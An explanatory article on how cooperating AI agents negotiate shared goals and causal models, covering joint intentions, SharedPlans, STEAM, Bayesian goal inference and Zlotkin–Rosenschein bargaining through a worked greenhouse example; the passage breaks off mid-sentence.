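# How cooperating AI agents negotiate shared goals and causal models

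## What do cooperating agents have to agree on?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and chooses how to act on them to meet the objectives its designers gave it. One example is a program that books freight for a shop and picks the carrier and the hour itself. The shop is the agent's principal, which is the person or organisation it acts for. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, adopted a similar definition of an agent and observed that most problems need several agents, because information, viewpoints and interests lie with different parties.

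Before agents that work together can choose a plan, they have to agree on what they are trying to achieve and what they think their actions will cause. Many older agent designs stored these separately, as desires and beliefs, and stored the plans the agent had committed to as intentions. As Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agents built on large language models have no such explicit store. Their knowledge is implicit in the weights of a neural network, and a new fact given in a prompt lasts only for that session. Two such agents can hold different beliefs about the world, and nobody can inspect those beliefs unless someone has the agents write them out.

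Agents usually settle differences by negotiation, which Jennings and colleagues describe as the process by which a group reaches a mutually acceptable agreement on some matter. They hold that cooperative agents need to negotiate as much as self-interested ones do. Each agent controls its own behaviour, so the others have to convince it.

### Goals, causal models and interventions

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as a living tomato crop tomorrow morning. It doesn't specify what the agent would give up to reach it. A utility function adds this information by assigning a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A grower might put a saved crop at 10 and a lost one at 0. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. *The current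 state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) warns that comparing one agent's utilities with another's requires a further assumption about scale, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices.

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. In a greenhouse, the crop's survival might depend on mould, mould on humidity, and humidity on whether the vents are open. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) separates the variables that the equations determine from outside factors, such as the weather in this example. The equations involve no chance, but the model still needs probabilities because nobody knows the outside factors for certain.

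An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces the model's equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that X has the value x. Suppose automatic vents open on warm days, and the logbook shows crops thriving whenever the vents were open. The logbook therefore doesn't separate the effect of the vents from the effect of the warmth. Forcing the vents open on a freezing night, do(vents = open), may kill the crop.

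Knowing what caused something is also different from knowing what to change. Alrajeh and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but stopping only her would not have saved it, because Billy's rock would have hit it instead. Two agents could disagree about which throw was to blame and still agree that saving the bottle required stopping both. Agreement about the effects of interventions is therefore enough for choosing a plan.

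### The greenhouse

Ada and Ben run a greenhouse, and bad weather is coming. They could be two growers or two programs acting for growers, and the same calculations would apply. They must choose between ventilating and heating, and each job requires both of them. If they cannot agree, they do neither, and the crop dies.

In version one, Ada and Ben disagree about the causal model, but both value a saved crop at 10. Ada thinks the danger is mould, and her model gives a 0.8 chance of saving the crop by ventilating and 0.4 by heating. Ben thinks the danger is frost, and his model gives the reverse. For Ada, ventilating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and heating 0.4 × 10 = 4. For Ben, ventilating has an expected utility of 4 and heating 8.

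In version two, the cost dispute, Ada and Ben share a model in which each plan has a 0.6 chance of working. Ventilating lowers Ada's payoff by 2 because her seedlings stand in the draught, and heating lowers Ben's by 2 because he buys the fuel. Ada therefore expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from heating and 6 − 2 = 4 from ventilating, and Ben expects the reverse.

| | Ventilate: Ada | Ventilate: Ben | Heat: Ada | Heat: Ben |
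|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model dispute | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Cost dispute | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Ada and Ben swap sides between the two versions, but a bystander who hears only that one partner wants the vents open and the other wants the heater on cannot tell which dispute they are having.

The two disputes need different remedies. In the model dispute, Ada and Ben can look up what happened on similar nights, or ventilate one cold frame, heat another and count the surviving plants. If the results support Ada, ventilating is worth 8 to both of them and the dispute is settled. If the frost is due tonight, the evidence will come too late and they will have to choose while still disagreeing. In the cost dispute, they already agree on every fact, so they need a deal or a rule for deciding that both accept.

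That holds because the two plans have equal or nearly equal chances of saving the crop. Ada would put up with the draught if ventilating raised the chance by more than 0.2, since 0.2 × 10 equals her cost of 2, and Ben would buy the fuel on the same terms. So evidence that one plan's chance is more than 0.2 higher would also settle the dispute over costs, but evidence of a smaller difference would not.

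The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, where the parties hold beliefs that cannot all be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they have wishes that cannot all be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the distinction with two medical researchers. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works, or they may agree that treatments for two diseases would work but disagree about which one deserves the limited money. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson thought that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but that a conflict of attitudes may remain even when the parties agree completely on the facts. Most real disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, a union and a company want different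 wages, and they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen.

Using the wrong remedy for a disagreement can have serious consequences. In *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, Walton and Macagno (2007) say that persuasion starts from conflicting views and negotiation from conflicting interests. They discuss a builder who proposes foundations two feet deep when the owner expects five. The builder argues that it is his turn to win because he gave way on the roof girders. A sensible owner would refuse the trade and ask about soil, building standards and earthquake risk. Three and a half feet would be a good compromise between two interests, but the house might still collapse.

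The opposite move is to present a conflict of interest as a question of fact. In another of Walton and Macagno's cases, a wife offers to cook if her husband will wash the dishes, and he asks why he should, as if she had made a claim that needed defending. An agent in the cost dispute has a stronger reason to do this. Suppose that Ada, who wants to avoid the draught, claims that heating has a 0.9 chance of saving the crop. If Ben believes her, heating looks worth 9 − 2 = 7 to him, against 6 for ventilating, so he agrees to buy the fuel, although his true expected utility from heating is 4. Anyone who hopes to settle disputes by pooling models has to account for such misreports.

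### Offers, reasons and rules

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules for which messages agents may send, in what order, and when a deal is made. The standard protocol for two parties is alternating offers. Ada proposes heating, and Ben accepts, walks away or makes a counter-offer, which Ada then answers. A strategy is an agent's own way of choosing its messages within the protocol. For example, the protocol allows but does not require Ada to insist on heating for three rounds and then offer to ventilate if Ben moves her seedlings. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) uses "strategy" to mean how and when an agent makes concessions, while *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) divides a strategy into a way of bidding and a way of accepting.

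The disagreement outcome is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. For Ada and Ben it is a dead crop, worth 0 to each. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating language models, a buyer earns its price limit minus the price it pays, or 0 if there is no deal. A buyer with a limit of 100 who pays 80 therefore earns 20. The disagreement outcome can be worth more than 0 when an agent has other options. *PieArena* (2026), another such test, uses each party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning its most valuable option outside the talks. If a neighbour offered Ada greenhouse space worth 5 to her, she would refuse to ventilate in the cost dispute, since that is worth only 4, and Ben would have to accept heating or lose her help.

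An agreement is Pareto optimal if no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. In the cost dispute, both plans are Pareto optimal, because switching from one to the other always makes either Ada or Ben worse off by 2. Letting the crop die is not, since either plan would be better for both of them. Pareto optimality therefore requires Ada and Ben to agree on a plan but doesn't determine which one.

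Whether a deal is Pareto optimal depends on the causal model behind the agents' utilities, an assumption the definition leaves unstated. In the model dispute, both plans are again Pareto optimal by the agents' own estimates, because Ada expects to do worse with heating and Ben expects to do worse with ventilating. But if Ada's model is correct, ventilating is worth 8 to each of them and heating is worth 4, so an agreement to heat would be worse for both. Two agents can therefore bargain without error and still reach an outcome that neither would want if they knew the facts.

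Agents can exchange arguments as well as offers. Jennings and colleagues call proposals and counter-proposals bald statements of what agents want, whereas arguments can change what the other side will accept or how it rates the options. A humidity record and a threat are both arguments in this sense, but the threat changes Ben's mind without teaching him anything about mould.

Negotiation in either form leaves each agent free to refuse. Aggregation instead uses a fixed rule to turn the agents' votes, preferences or probabilities into a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a social decision to every combination of individual votes. Majority rule is the familiar example, but it can't settle a disagreement between Ada and Ben because their two votes would tie.

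No rule of this kind can break the tie while treating both voters and both plans alike. If the rule treats the voters alike, "Ada ventilate, Ben heat" must give the same result as "Ada heat, Ben ventilate". If it treats the plans alike, reversing both votes must reverse the result. Reversing both votes turns one of these combinations into the other, so the result would have to stay the same and also be reversed, which is possible only if it is a tie. To get a decision, the pair must favour a voter (Ada decides) or a plan (heat unless both want to ventilate).

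Averaging the probabilities also fails to settle which plan to choose. Ada's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4 for ventilating average to 0.6, as do their figures for heating, so both plans are worth 6.

With more agents, combining their judgments becomes useful for questions of fact. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right and make their errors independently. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The conditions are hard to meet, and if each voter is more often wrong than right, a larger group does worse. A hundred independent and fairly competent growers could vote usefully on whether mould or frost is the danger. The theorem doesn't apply to who should bear a cost of 2, because that question has no correct answer for a majority to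 find.

### Two separate literatures

Research on goals and research on causal models developed largely separately. The study of bargaining builds on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory (1944) and the bargaining models of John Nash (1950) and Ariel Rubinstein (1982). *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) still uses those three works to judge negotiations between language models. Most of this work fixes the utilities before the talks begin, and Vente and colleagues report that an agent's preferences are usually assumed to be static and completely known in advance. They add that several authors see a benefit in agents that can revise their beliefs about the facts, since a mistaken assumption could otherwise make the talks fail. A bargaining model that starts from utilities would represent the model dispute only as the numbers 8, 4, 4 and 8, and would leave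 out the mould and the frost that produced them.

Researchers had long studied how to combine experts' probabilities, but Alrajeh and colleagues found "surprisingly little work on combining causal judgments". They knew of only one earlier paper, by Bradley, Dietrich and List. Its main result was an impossibility theorem, which showed that no way of merging causal models satisfies a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions.

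In 2023, Hammond, Fox and colleagues wrote in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that there had been no formal framework for both causal and game-theoretic reasoning. They proposed one, the causal game, which adds each agent's decisions and utility to a causal model. An analyst can use it to work out, for example, whether setting a variable to some value would raise one agent's expected payoff in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The analyst specifies the game and its causal links, so the framework doesn't explain how Ada and Ben would come to share that description when each starts from a different one.

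## When does a goal belong to the group?

Suppose Ada and Ben both want the crop to survive the night, and each knows that the other wants it too. They still don't have a group goal, because either can give up for private reasons without telling the other.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with cars. Drivers in a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and obey the same signs. In the paper's example, A leads and B follows until B recognises the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer intend to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off. If B recognises a street, he has what he wanted and may pull over.

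Considerate drivers wouldn't do that, but their convoy can break up too. B may see A make an odd turn, conclude that A is lost and make other plans. Or B may have engine trouble but be afraid to stop, in case A takes this to mean that B knows the way. Neither driver has given up in these cases, but the convoy can still break up because each could have done so without the other knowing. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

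### The joint persistent goal

Their definition starts with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true and wants p to become true. It must also keep wanting p until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds. For Ben, p might be "we have heated the greenhouse through the night" and q might be "frost is coming".

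The definition can't be extended to two agents just by replacing belief with mutual belief. Ada and Ben mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. If Ben alone discovers that the burner's tank has split, he has to stop aiming at heating because he now believes it impossible. Yet the extended definition would require both of them to keep the goal until they mutually believe it is impossible. Letting everyone quit once mutual belief lapses would be no better, since any doubt about a partner would then end the agreement.

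Levesque and colleagues therefore ask less of each member. A member has p as a weak goal in any of three cases:

- The member doesn't believe that p is true yet and wants it to become true.
- The member believes that p is true and has the goal of making this mutually believed.
- The member believes that p can never be true and has the goal of making that mutually believed.

Ada and Ben have a joint persistent goal when three clauses hold:

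1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

The 1990 definition of a weak goal doesn't cover a member who alone learns that q, the reason for the goal, no longer holds. The version in lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone covers this case, so a member who believes the goal is irrelevant must also aim to tell the team.

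When Ben finds the split tank, he no longer wants to heat, so the joint persistent goal ends. He still has a weak goal under the third clause, which commits him to telling Ada.

The cost dispute shows why this duty matters. Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed to heat, and Ada is sealing the vents when the tank splits at nine o'clock. Without the duty, Ben may decide that the night is lost and go home without telling Ada. She keeps sealing vents for a burner that can't light, and by the time she finds out, it is too late to do anything else. The crop dies, which gives each of them a utility of 0. If Ben had called her at nine, there would have been time to ventilate, with an expected utility of 4 for Ada and 6 for Ben.

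If one partner learns that the goal has been met or no longer matters and says nothing, the other wastes effort. If Ben alone hears that the frost has missed the valley, Ada may sit up all night with a burner that nobody needs. Even when nothing has gone wrong, Ada may see Ben's van leave at ten, assume that he has quit, and go home, although he has only gone for fuel. If both accept a duty to tell each other when the goal no longer stands, she can take his silence as a sign that it still does.

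The definition also commits Ada to keep working when she only suspects that Ben has given up. According to Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991), agents who accept such overheads get a way to share work that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

Agents have a joint intention to do an action when they have a joint persistent goal of having done it together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why people lifting a piano say "ready" at the start and why people in conversation keep saying "uh-huh".

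### Planning together with gaps

Ada and Ben could hold a joint persistent goal of saving the crop without knowing how to do it. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) object that accounts based on joint intentions don't ensure that the members' separate plans fit together. Their SharedPlans account builds a group's plan from individuals' beliefs and intentions, without an irreducible group intention.

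Its basic unit is the recipe, a set of smaller actions and constraints such that doing the actions under those constraints amounts to doing the whole task. A recipe thus includes a claim about what the actions will cause. In the model dispute, Ada and Ben both want the crop saved but disagree about which recipe would save it.

A group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe in a complete list of steps and are all committed to the group's success. Each step also needs a member or subgroup with a full plan for it, or an outside contractor. Members don't have to know the details of steps they aren't doing. In Grosz and Kraus's dinner example, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Dan must believe that Kate has a workable recipe, but he doesn't need to know what it is. They both need to know the dessert recipe.

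Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something be so. Kate can intend to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and eventually to acting. She can't intend to make Dan's lasagna, because that is his action, but she can intend that he be able to make it. That intention keeps her from adopting conflicting ones and can lead her to help Dan or warn him of a problem, but it doesn't by itself start her planning.

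Suppose there is one lasagna pan and Kate wants it for her appetizer. If she intended only that she and Dan make dinner, she could take the pan, since Dan could make spaghetti instead. She leaves it for him because she also intends that he be able to make lasagna. By contrast, a contractor Kate and Dan hire to redo their floors must do the floors but need not care whether the rest of the renovation succeeds.

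Most plans have gaps when work begins. In a partial SharedPlan, the members may not have chosen a complete recipe or decided who does what. They may also have potential intentions, which they are considering but haven't yet checked against their other commitments. Grosz and Kraus count a partial plan as a SharedPlan only if the group also has a full SharedPlan for completing it. For example, people who buy a bicycle in a box can have a plan to build it even if they know only that the instructions are inside, because they know how to find out the rest.

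Ada and Ben could likewise begin the evening with a partial SharedPlan to save the crop and a full SharedPlan for choosing between heat and air. The account requires the group to have some procedure for making that choice but doesn't specify one, so it shows where their dispute over causal models fits in a plan but not how to resolve it.

Letting members plan privately can also lead to conflicts. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all in her mushroom puffs even though she sincerely intends that he succeed. Telling everyone every detail would prevent this, but Grosz and Kraus consider that much communication impractical. They leave designers to decide how much members should share, depending on how damaging an unforeseen conflict would be.

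### STEAM

Both theories are specifications for designers. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) implements them in a system called STEAM ("a Shell for TEAMwork"), which builds a hierarchy of joint intentions that resembles a partial SharedPlan. Tambe used STEAM's roughly 300 general teamwork rules for three teams: one of attack helicopters and one of transport helicopters with escorts, both in a military training simulator, and one of players in the RoboCup simulated soccer tournament. The largest team had sixteen pilot agents.

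His reason for wanting general rules was a series of failures in 1995 and 1996. His group had first given the attack pilots hand-written coordination plans, such as an instruction for a scout to report when it had finished scouting. These worked with two or three pilots. As the teams and missions grew, the pilots failed in ways that nobody had foreseen:

- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
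- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and didn't inform the others, who planned a detour around it.
- A whole company ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that the mission was over.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

A duty to tell teammates would have directly addressed the first two failures. The company that ran out of ammunition had to draw the right conclusion before anyone could report it. The crashed scout is a harder case, since a destroyed agent can't report anything. STEAM therefore has team members monitor one another's performance and reassign a role when its holder fails. The definition of a joint persistent goal alone doesn't provide for this.

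Tambe also departed from the theory by accounting for the drawbacks of sending messages. Radio traffic takes time and may carry risks, so a STEAM agent weighs these drawbacks against the danger that the team will lose coordination without the message. In the greenhouse, suppose that calling means a loss of 0.5 for Ben and that there is a 0.2 chance that Ada won't notice the split tank in time. His expected loss from staying silent is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so he should call. If she is standing beside the burner and the chance is only 0.05, that expected loss falls to 0.3, which is less than the loss from calling, so he need not call.

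The failures listed come from the pilots before they used STEAM, so they show why teams need such a model but don't measure how much STEAM helped. Using the same rules in soccer and two kinds of helicopter mission is better evidence for Tambe's claim that teamwork can be programmed separately from the task.

### Inferring what "we" want

The accounts so far begin with agents who have already agreed on a goal. In another approach, the Imagined We, agents converge on a goal by watching each other. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from an ideal in which a single mind knows everything the agents know and controls their actions. No such mind exists, but each agent can imagine it and infer what it would want. If the agents imagine nearly the same mind, their actions will fit together.

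*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the inference as a search for the shared goal that best explains "our actions so far". The agent gives each candidate goal a prior probability, then calculates how likely a sensible team with that goal would be to act as this one did. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1.

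Suppose Ada and Ben have said nothing and start with a probability of 0.5 that the team is heating and 0.5 that it is ventilating. Ben walks to the fuel shed, which he would do with probability 0.8 if the team were heating and 0.2 if it were ventilating. Ada steps towards the vents, which she would do with probability 0.3 if the team were heating, since someone has to seal the vents, and 0.6 if it were ventilating.

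| Joint goal | Prior | Ben's walk | Ada's step | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Ventilate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Ada treats her own step as evidence along with Ben's. If he saw the same things and uses the same probabilities, he also gives heating a probability of 0.67. Both then act on the more probable goal, and their next actions make that goal even more probable, so they converge on it without exchanging a message. According to Stacy and colleagues, earlier work showed that such agents can settle on one of many goals even when they observe each other imperfectly.

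Communication speeds this up. Ben would call out "fuel!" with probability 0.9 when heating and 0.1 when ventilating, so hearing it raises the probability of heating from 0.67 to about 0.95.

Stacy and colleagues tested how well such sparse messages work. In their simulation, a signaller and a receiver stand in a grid among items of three shapes and three colours, and only the signaller knows which item is the target. Both gain 8 points if either reaches it, and both lose 1 point for every step. The signaller may walk to an item, quit, or send a free message naming one colour or one shape. With six or more items, every true message fits at least two of them.

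The receiver can narrow the choice by considering who should walk to the item. If the signaller says "red" and one of two red items is beside her, she probably means the other, because she would have fetched the nearer one herself. Stacy and colleagues compared agents that combined this reasoning with reasoning about word choice, called Imagined We agents, with agents that used only one of the two. They ran 2,000 trials per model and analysed those in which sending the receiver was the best solution. With nine items, the Imagined We agents earned 71.5% of what perfectly informed agents would have earned. Pairs earned 3.7% when the receiver considered only word choice, and 19.4% when the agents considered only the division of labour.

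Longer chains of reasoning about what the other agent will think helped less than this shared view of the task. With six items, the simplest Imagined We pair earned 77.7% of the optimum in one layout and 64.0% in another. Among pairs that interpreted messages by word choice alone, the most sophisticated earned 50.0% and 44.5%. These results come from computer simulations, so they show that the method can work but not that people use it.

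Ying and colleagues compared their model with 120 participants, who watched a human figure and a robot cooperate to reach one of four gems behind locked doors and picked out the gems the team might be after. Half of the participants also saw an opening instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The average probability that participants assigned to the true goal was as follows.

| | Start | Midpoint | End |
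|---|---|---|---|
| With instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

People who were given the instruction started far ahead, but those who only watched the actions had almost caught up by the end. The model's estimates correlated closely with people's, at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The participants and the model were both outside observers, so the study shows that people can infer a team's goal from its behaviour and speech, but not how well team members do so while they are also acting.

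### Movements as messages

A team member can also move in a way that makes the goal easier to recognize. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) models this with active inference, in which an agent scores its plans by how well they lead to preferred outcomes and how much uncertainty they remove. Two agents walk through a small maze and succeed only if both end up at the red button or both at the blue one. The short route takes three moves and passes through a central corridor, so it doesn't reveal the destination until the last move. The long route takes five moves around the edge but reveals the destination early.

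In one simulation, a leader knew that the goal was red and a follower didn't. Over 100 repetitions, leaders strongly favoured the long route for the first five trials. From about the tenth trial, when followers had become fairly sure of the goal, leaders were more likely to take the short route. The leader wasn't programmed to teach, but informing the follower reduced its own uncertainty, because its beliefs covered the joint outcome and it was certain about the colour but not about where the follower would go. When Maisto and colleagues removed the uncertainty term from the scoring, leaders took the long route less often and the pairs' success rate rose more slowly.

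In another simulation, neither agent knew the goal. They usually settled on one colour after a few trials and then succeeded almost every time. When the modellers stopped each agent from inferring a goal from the other's position, the pair kept switching between colours and performed far worse, even though both still learned at the end of each trial whether they had succeeded.

### Mutual belief and commitment

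The logical accounts depend on mutual belief, and Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach it. A well-known puzzle called the coordinated attack problem shows that this assumption is, strictly speaking, false when messages are unreliable. Suppose Ben texts Ada that the tank has split and that they should both go and ventilate, which is useless for one person alone. Any text may get lost. Ada replies, but she can't be sure that her reply arrived, so Ben confirms it, but then he can't be sure that his confirmation arrived.

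No fixed number of texts is enough to guarantee that they go together or not at all. Suppose some exchange did guarantee this, and take the shortest run of delivered texts after which both go. The sender of the last text can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender goes either way. The receiver must then also go without it, so a shorter run would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption that the run was the shortest, unless both would go with no texts at all.

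Ben can still become very confident that Ada has received a text. If each text has an independent 0.9 chance of arriving and he sends three, she gets at least one with probability 0.999. That is enough for a greenhouse, but it isn't mutual belief, and under a literal reading of the joint persistent goal Ben would have to keep confirming forever. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that an expiry date can be built into the condition q to avoid this. If Ada and Ben agree face to face that the commitment ends at eight in the morning, and both have working clocks, they can stop then without sending a message.

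By the definition, Ada and Ben also have no joint commitment if Ben believes that Ada doubts his commitment, even if she doesn't. Levesque and colleagues accept this consequence and give international treaties as an example of agreements with this problem.

The inferential accounts replace certainty with probability, but the problem of what each agent knows about the other's view remains. Stacy and colleagues let both agents see almost the whole grid, and Maisto and colleagues give each agent the other's positions and actions directly. Suppose that Ada is facing the other way when Ben walks to the fuel shed. Her only evidence is her own step, so the probability she assigns to heating falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.30) = 0.33, while Ben's is still 0.67. They set off to do different jobs, even though both have applied the same rule correctly.

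A high probability doesn't commit anyone to the goal either. Stacy and colleagues describe their agents as committed to a joint intention, but the signaller in their task may quit whenever that looks more rewarding. Maisto and colleagues tested something close to a broken commitment by switching one agent's goal between trials without warning the other. The pair usually failed for one or a few trials before settling on the new colour. Those failures matter little in a maze that can be repeated a hundred times, but they would matter more to Ada and Ben, who have only one night.

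A designer could combine the two approaches by having agents infer a likely goal and then confirm it with an explicit commitment, including the duty to tell. That would still favour whoever moves first. In the table above, heating won because Ben's walk to the shed was more revealing than Ada's step towards the vents. The calculation didn't include the merits of heating or the burden it would place on anyone. Agents who want different things would have a reason to rush to the shed, so they need a way to bargain over the goal before they commit to it.

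## How do agents with different goals bargain their way to a common one?

In the cost dispute, Ada prefers heating and Ben prefers ventilating. No fixed rule that treats both growers and both plans alike can break the tie, but a coin toss can. Agreeing to the toss gives each grower an even chance of 6 or 4, which is worth 5 on average, while failing to agree is worth 0. The coin toss is one of many possible deals, so agents who bargain over goals have to work out which deals are available, which ones both would accept, and how to settle on one.

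### Goals as sets of end states

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, developed a theory of how agents with different goals can agree on a common one. A state-oriented domain consists of the possible states of the world, the agents, the joint plans that lead from one state to another, and the cost to each agent of its role in each plan. An agent's goal is the set of end states it would accept. For example, a man who wants to be at work accepts every state in which he is there, regardless of where the car ends up. An end state either belongs to the set or doesn't, so a goal can't be partly achieved.

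These joint plans involve less commitment than the SharedPlans of Grosz and Kraus. If the man and his wife have one car, he can drop her at her office and drive on to his own. Each is committed only to getting to work and doing their part in the plan, so if she fell ill, he would go without her.

The worth of a goal to an agent is the highest expected cost the agent would bear to reach it. A deal consists of a joint plan that reaches both agents' goals and a probability p that the agents take the roles as assigned rather than swap them. An agent's utility from the deal is the worth of its goal minus the expected cost of its role. The negotiation set contains every deal that is Pareto optimal and gives neither agent a negative utility.

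Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that this set contains at least one deal exactly when some joint plan that reaches both goals meets two conditions. The two agents' worths must add up to at least the plan's total cost, and the smaller worth must be at least the cost of the less costly role. The second condition is needed because an agent whose goal is worth only 1 to it can't accept a role that costs 2, however much the other agent contributes.

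Their examples use robots that move blocks between numbered slots on a table. Each robot holds one block at a time, and each pick-up or put-down counts as one operation. Suppose a white block is in slot 1 and a black block is in slot 2. One robot wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the other wants the black block alone in slot 1. Working alone, either robot would need four operations, because it would have to move the other block out of the way first. Working together, each robot lifts one block and puts it down where the other block was, which takes each of them two operations. This is a cooperative situation, in which each agent is better off because the other is there.

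In a compromise situation, both agents would rather be alone, but both prefer some deal to leaving the world as it is. Suppose the first robot wants the white block in slot 2 and the second wants the black block in slot 1, each resting on another block. Alone, either robot could put its block on top of the other's in two operations. To satisfy both, they must fetch two grey blocks as bases, which takes eight operations, split into a role of six and a role of two. If the first robot's goal has a worth of 3 and the second's a worth of 6, they have 9 − 8 = 1 unit of utility to share. A lottery that gives the first robot the easy role with probability 7/8 splits this equally. Because the second robot values its goal more, it does more of the work on average, 5.5 operations to the first robot's 2.5, and each gains 0.5.

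The agents are in conflict when the negotiation set is empty. This happens if one robot's goal is white on top of black and the other's is black on top of white. It also happens when the agents could reach both goals, but doing so would take more work than they would accept.

Some agents set no limit on how much work they would do to reach a goal, so the goal has no fixed worth from which to subtract the work a deal requires. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose "tidy" agents for this case. A tidy agent offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent's share takes less work than acting alone. Two tidy agents can always find a deal if some joint plan reaches both goals.

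### Tossing a coin over the goal

Agents with conflicting goals can still agree on a lottery over whose goal to pursue. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, two robots share two stacks of two blocks each. Each robot wants to reverse a different stack and leave the other as it is. Each goal is worth 10. A robot working alone needs eight operations to reverse a stack, because it has to put both blocks somewhere else before rebuilding. If the robots toss a fair coin and the winner does the job alone, each expects a utility of ½ × (10 − 8) = 1.

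Two robots can reverse a stack with only two operations each, by lifting one block apiece and putting them back in the opposite order. They therefore do better to agree that both will work on the goal of whoever wins the toss. The winner gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the loser gets −2, so each has an expected utility of 3, which is more than the 2 it would get alone, even though no end state satisfies both robots. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a multi-plan deal because it includes one joint plan for each result of the toss.

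After the toss, however, the loser has to spend 2 on a goal it doesn't want, so it would be better off leaving. The theory assumes that agents keep their public commitments and that someone can monitor and enforce them. Bargaining can settle the goal, but the loser still needs a reason to keep working.

In a semi-cooperative deal, the agents do some work together, then toss a coin, and the winner carries on alone. This suits agents who disagree about only part of what they want. Suppose both robots want to reverse one stack, but one wants a separate block moved to the left and the other wants it moved to the right. Each goal has a worth of 12 and would take one robot ten operations. Tossing the coin at the start gives each an expected utility of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner needs only two more operations, so each expects ½ ×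 (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print 4 for this example, but that figure leaves out the 2 that the loser has already spent.)

Agents may prefer such a gamble even when they could reach both goals. In a larger example, two robots each have a goal worth 26, and the joint plan that achieves both goals costs each robot 24 on average, so each gains 2. Alternatively, they can do the shared part for 4 each and toss a coin for the right to finish alone, which costs the winner another 10. Only one robot then reaches its goal, but each has an expected utility of ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4. The gamble is better only because the goals are worth little more than they cost to achieve together. If each goal were worth more than 30, both robots would choose the plan that achieves both.

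### Conceding step by step

Suppose Ada and Ben are planning the greenhouse for the spring. Ada wants to raise seedlings, and Ben wants to grow tomatoes. They are considering four packages of goals. If they can't agree, the greenhouse stays empty, which is worth 0 to each.

| Package | Ada | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seedlings | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Mostly seedlings | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Mostly tomatoes | 6 | 7 | 42 |
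| All tomatoes | 3 | 9 | 27 |

All four packages are Pareto optimal, so the agents need another way to choose. One is the monotonic concession protocol. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes it as a formal version of how people naturally negotiate. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. After the opening round, each may repeat its last proposal or concede by proposing something the other agent likes better. They have a deal when either agent values the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail and both get the disagreement outcome. The talks can't go on forever, because there are only finitely many proposals and an agent can't go back to an earlier one.

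The protocol leaves open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that each agent compare what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed. With a disagreement outcome of 0, an agent's willingness to risk conflict is

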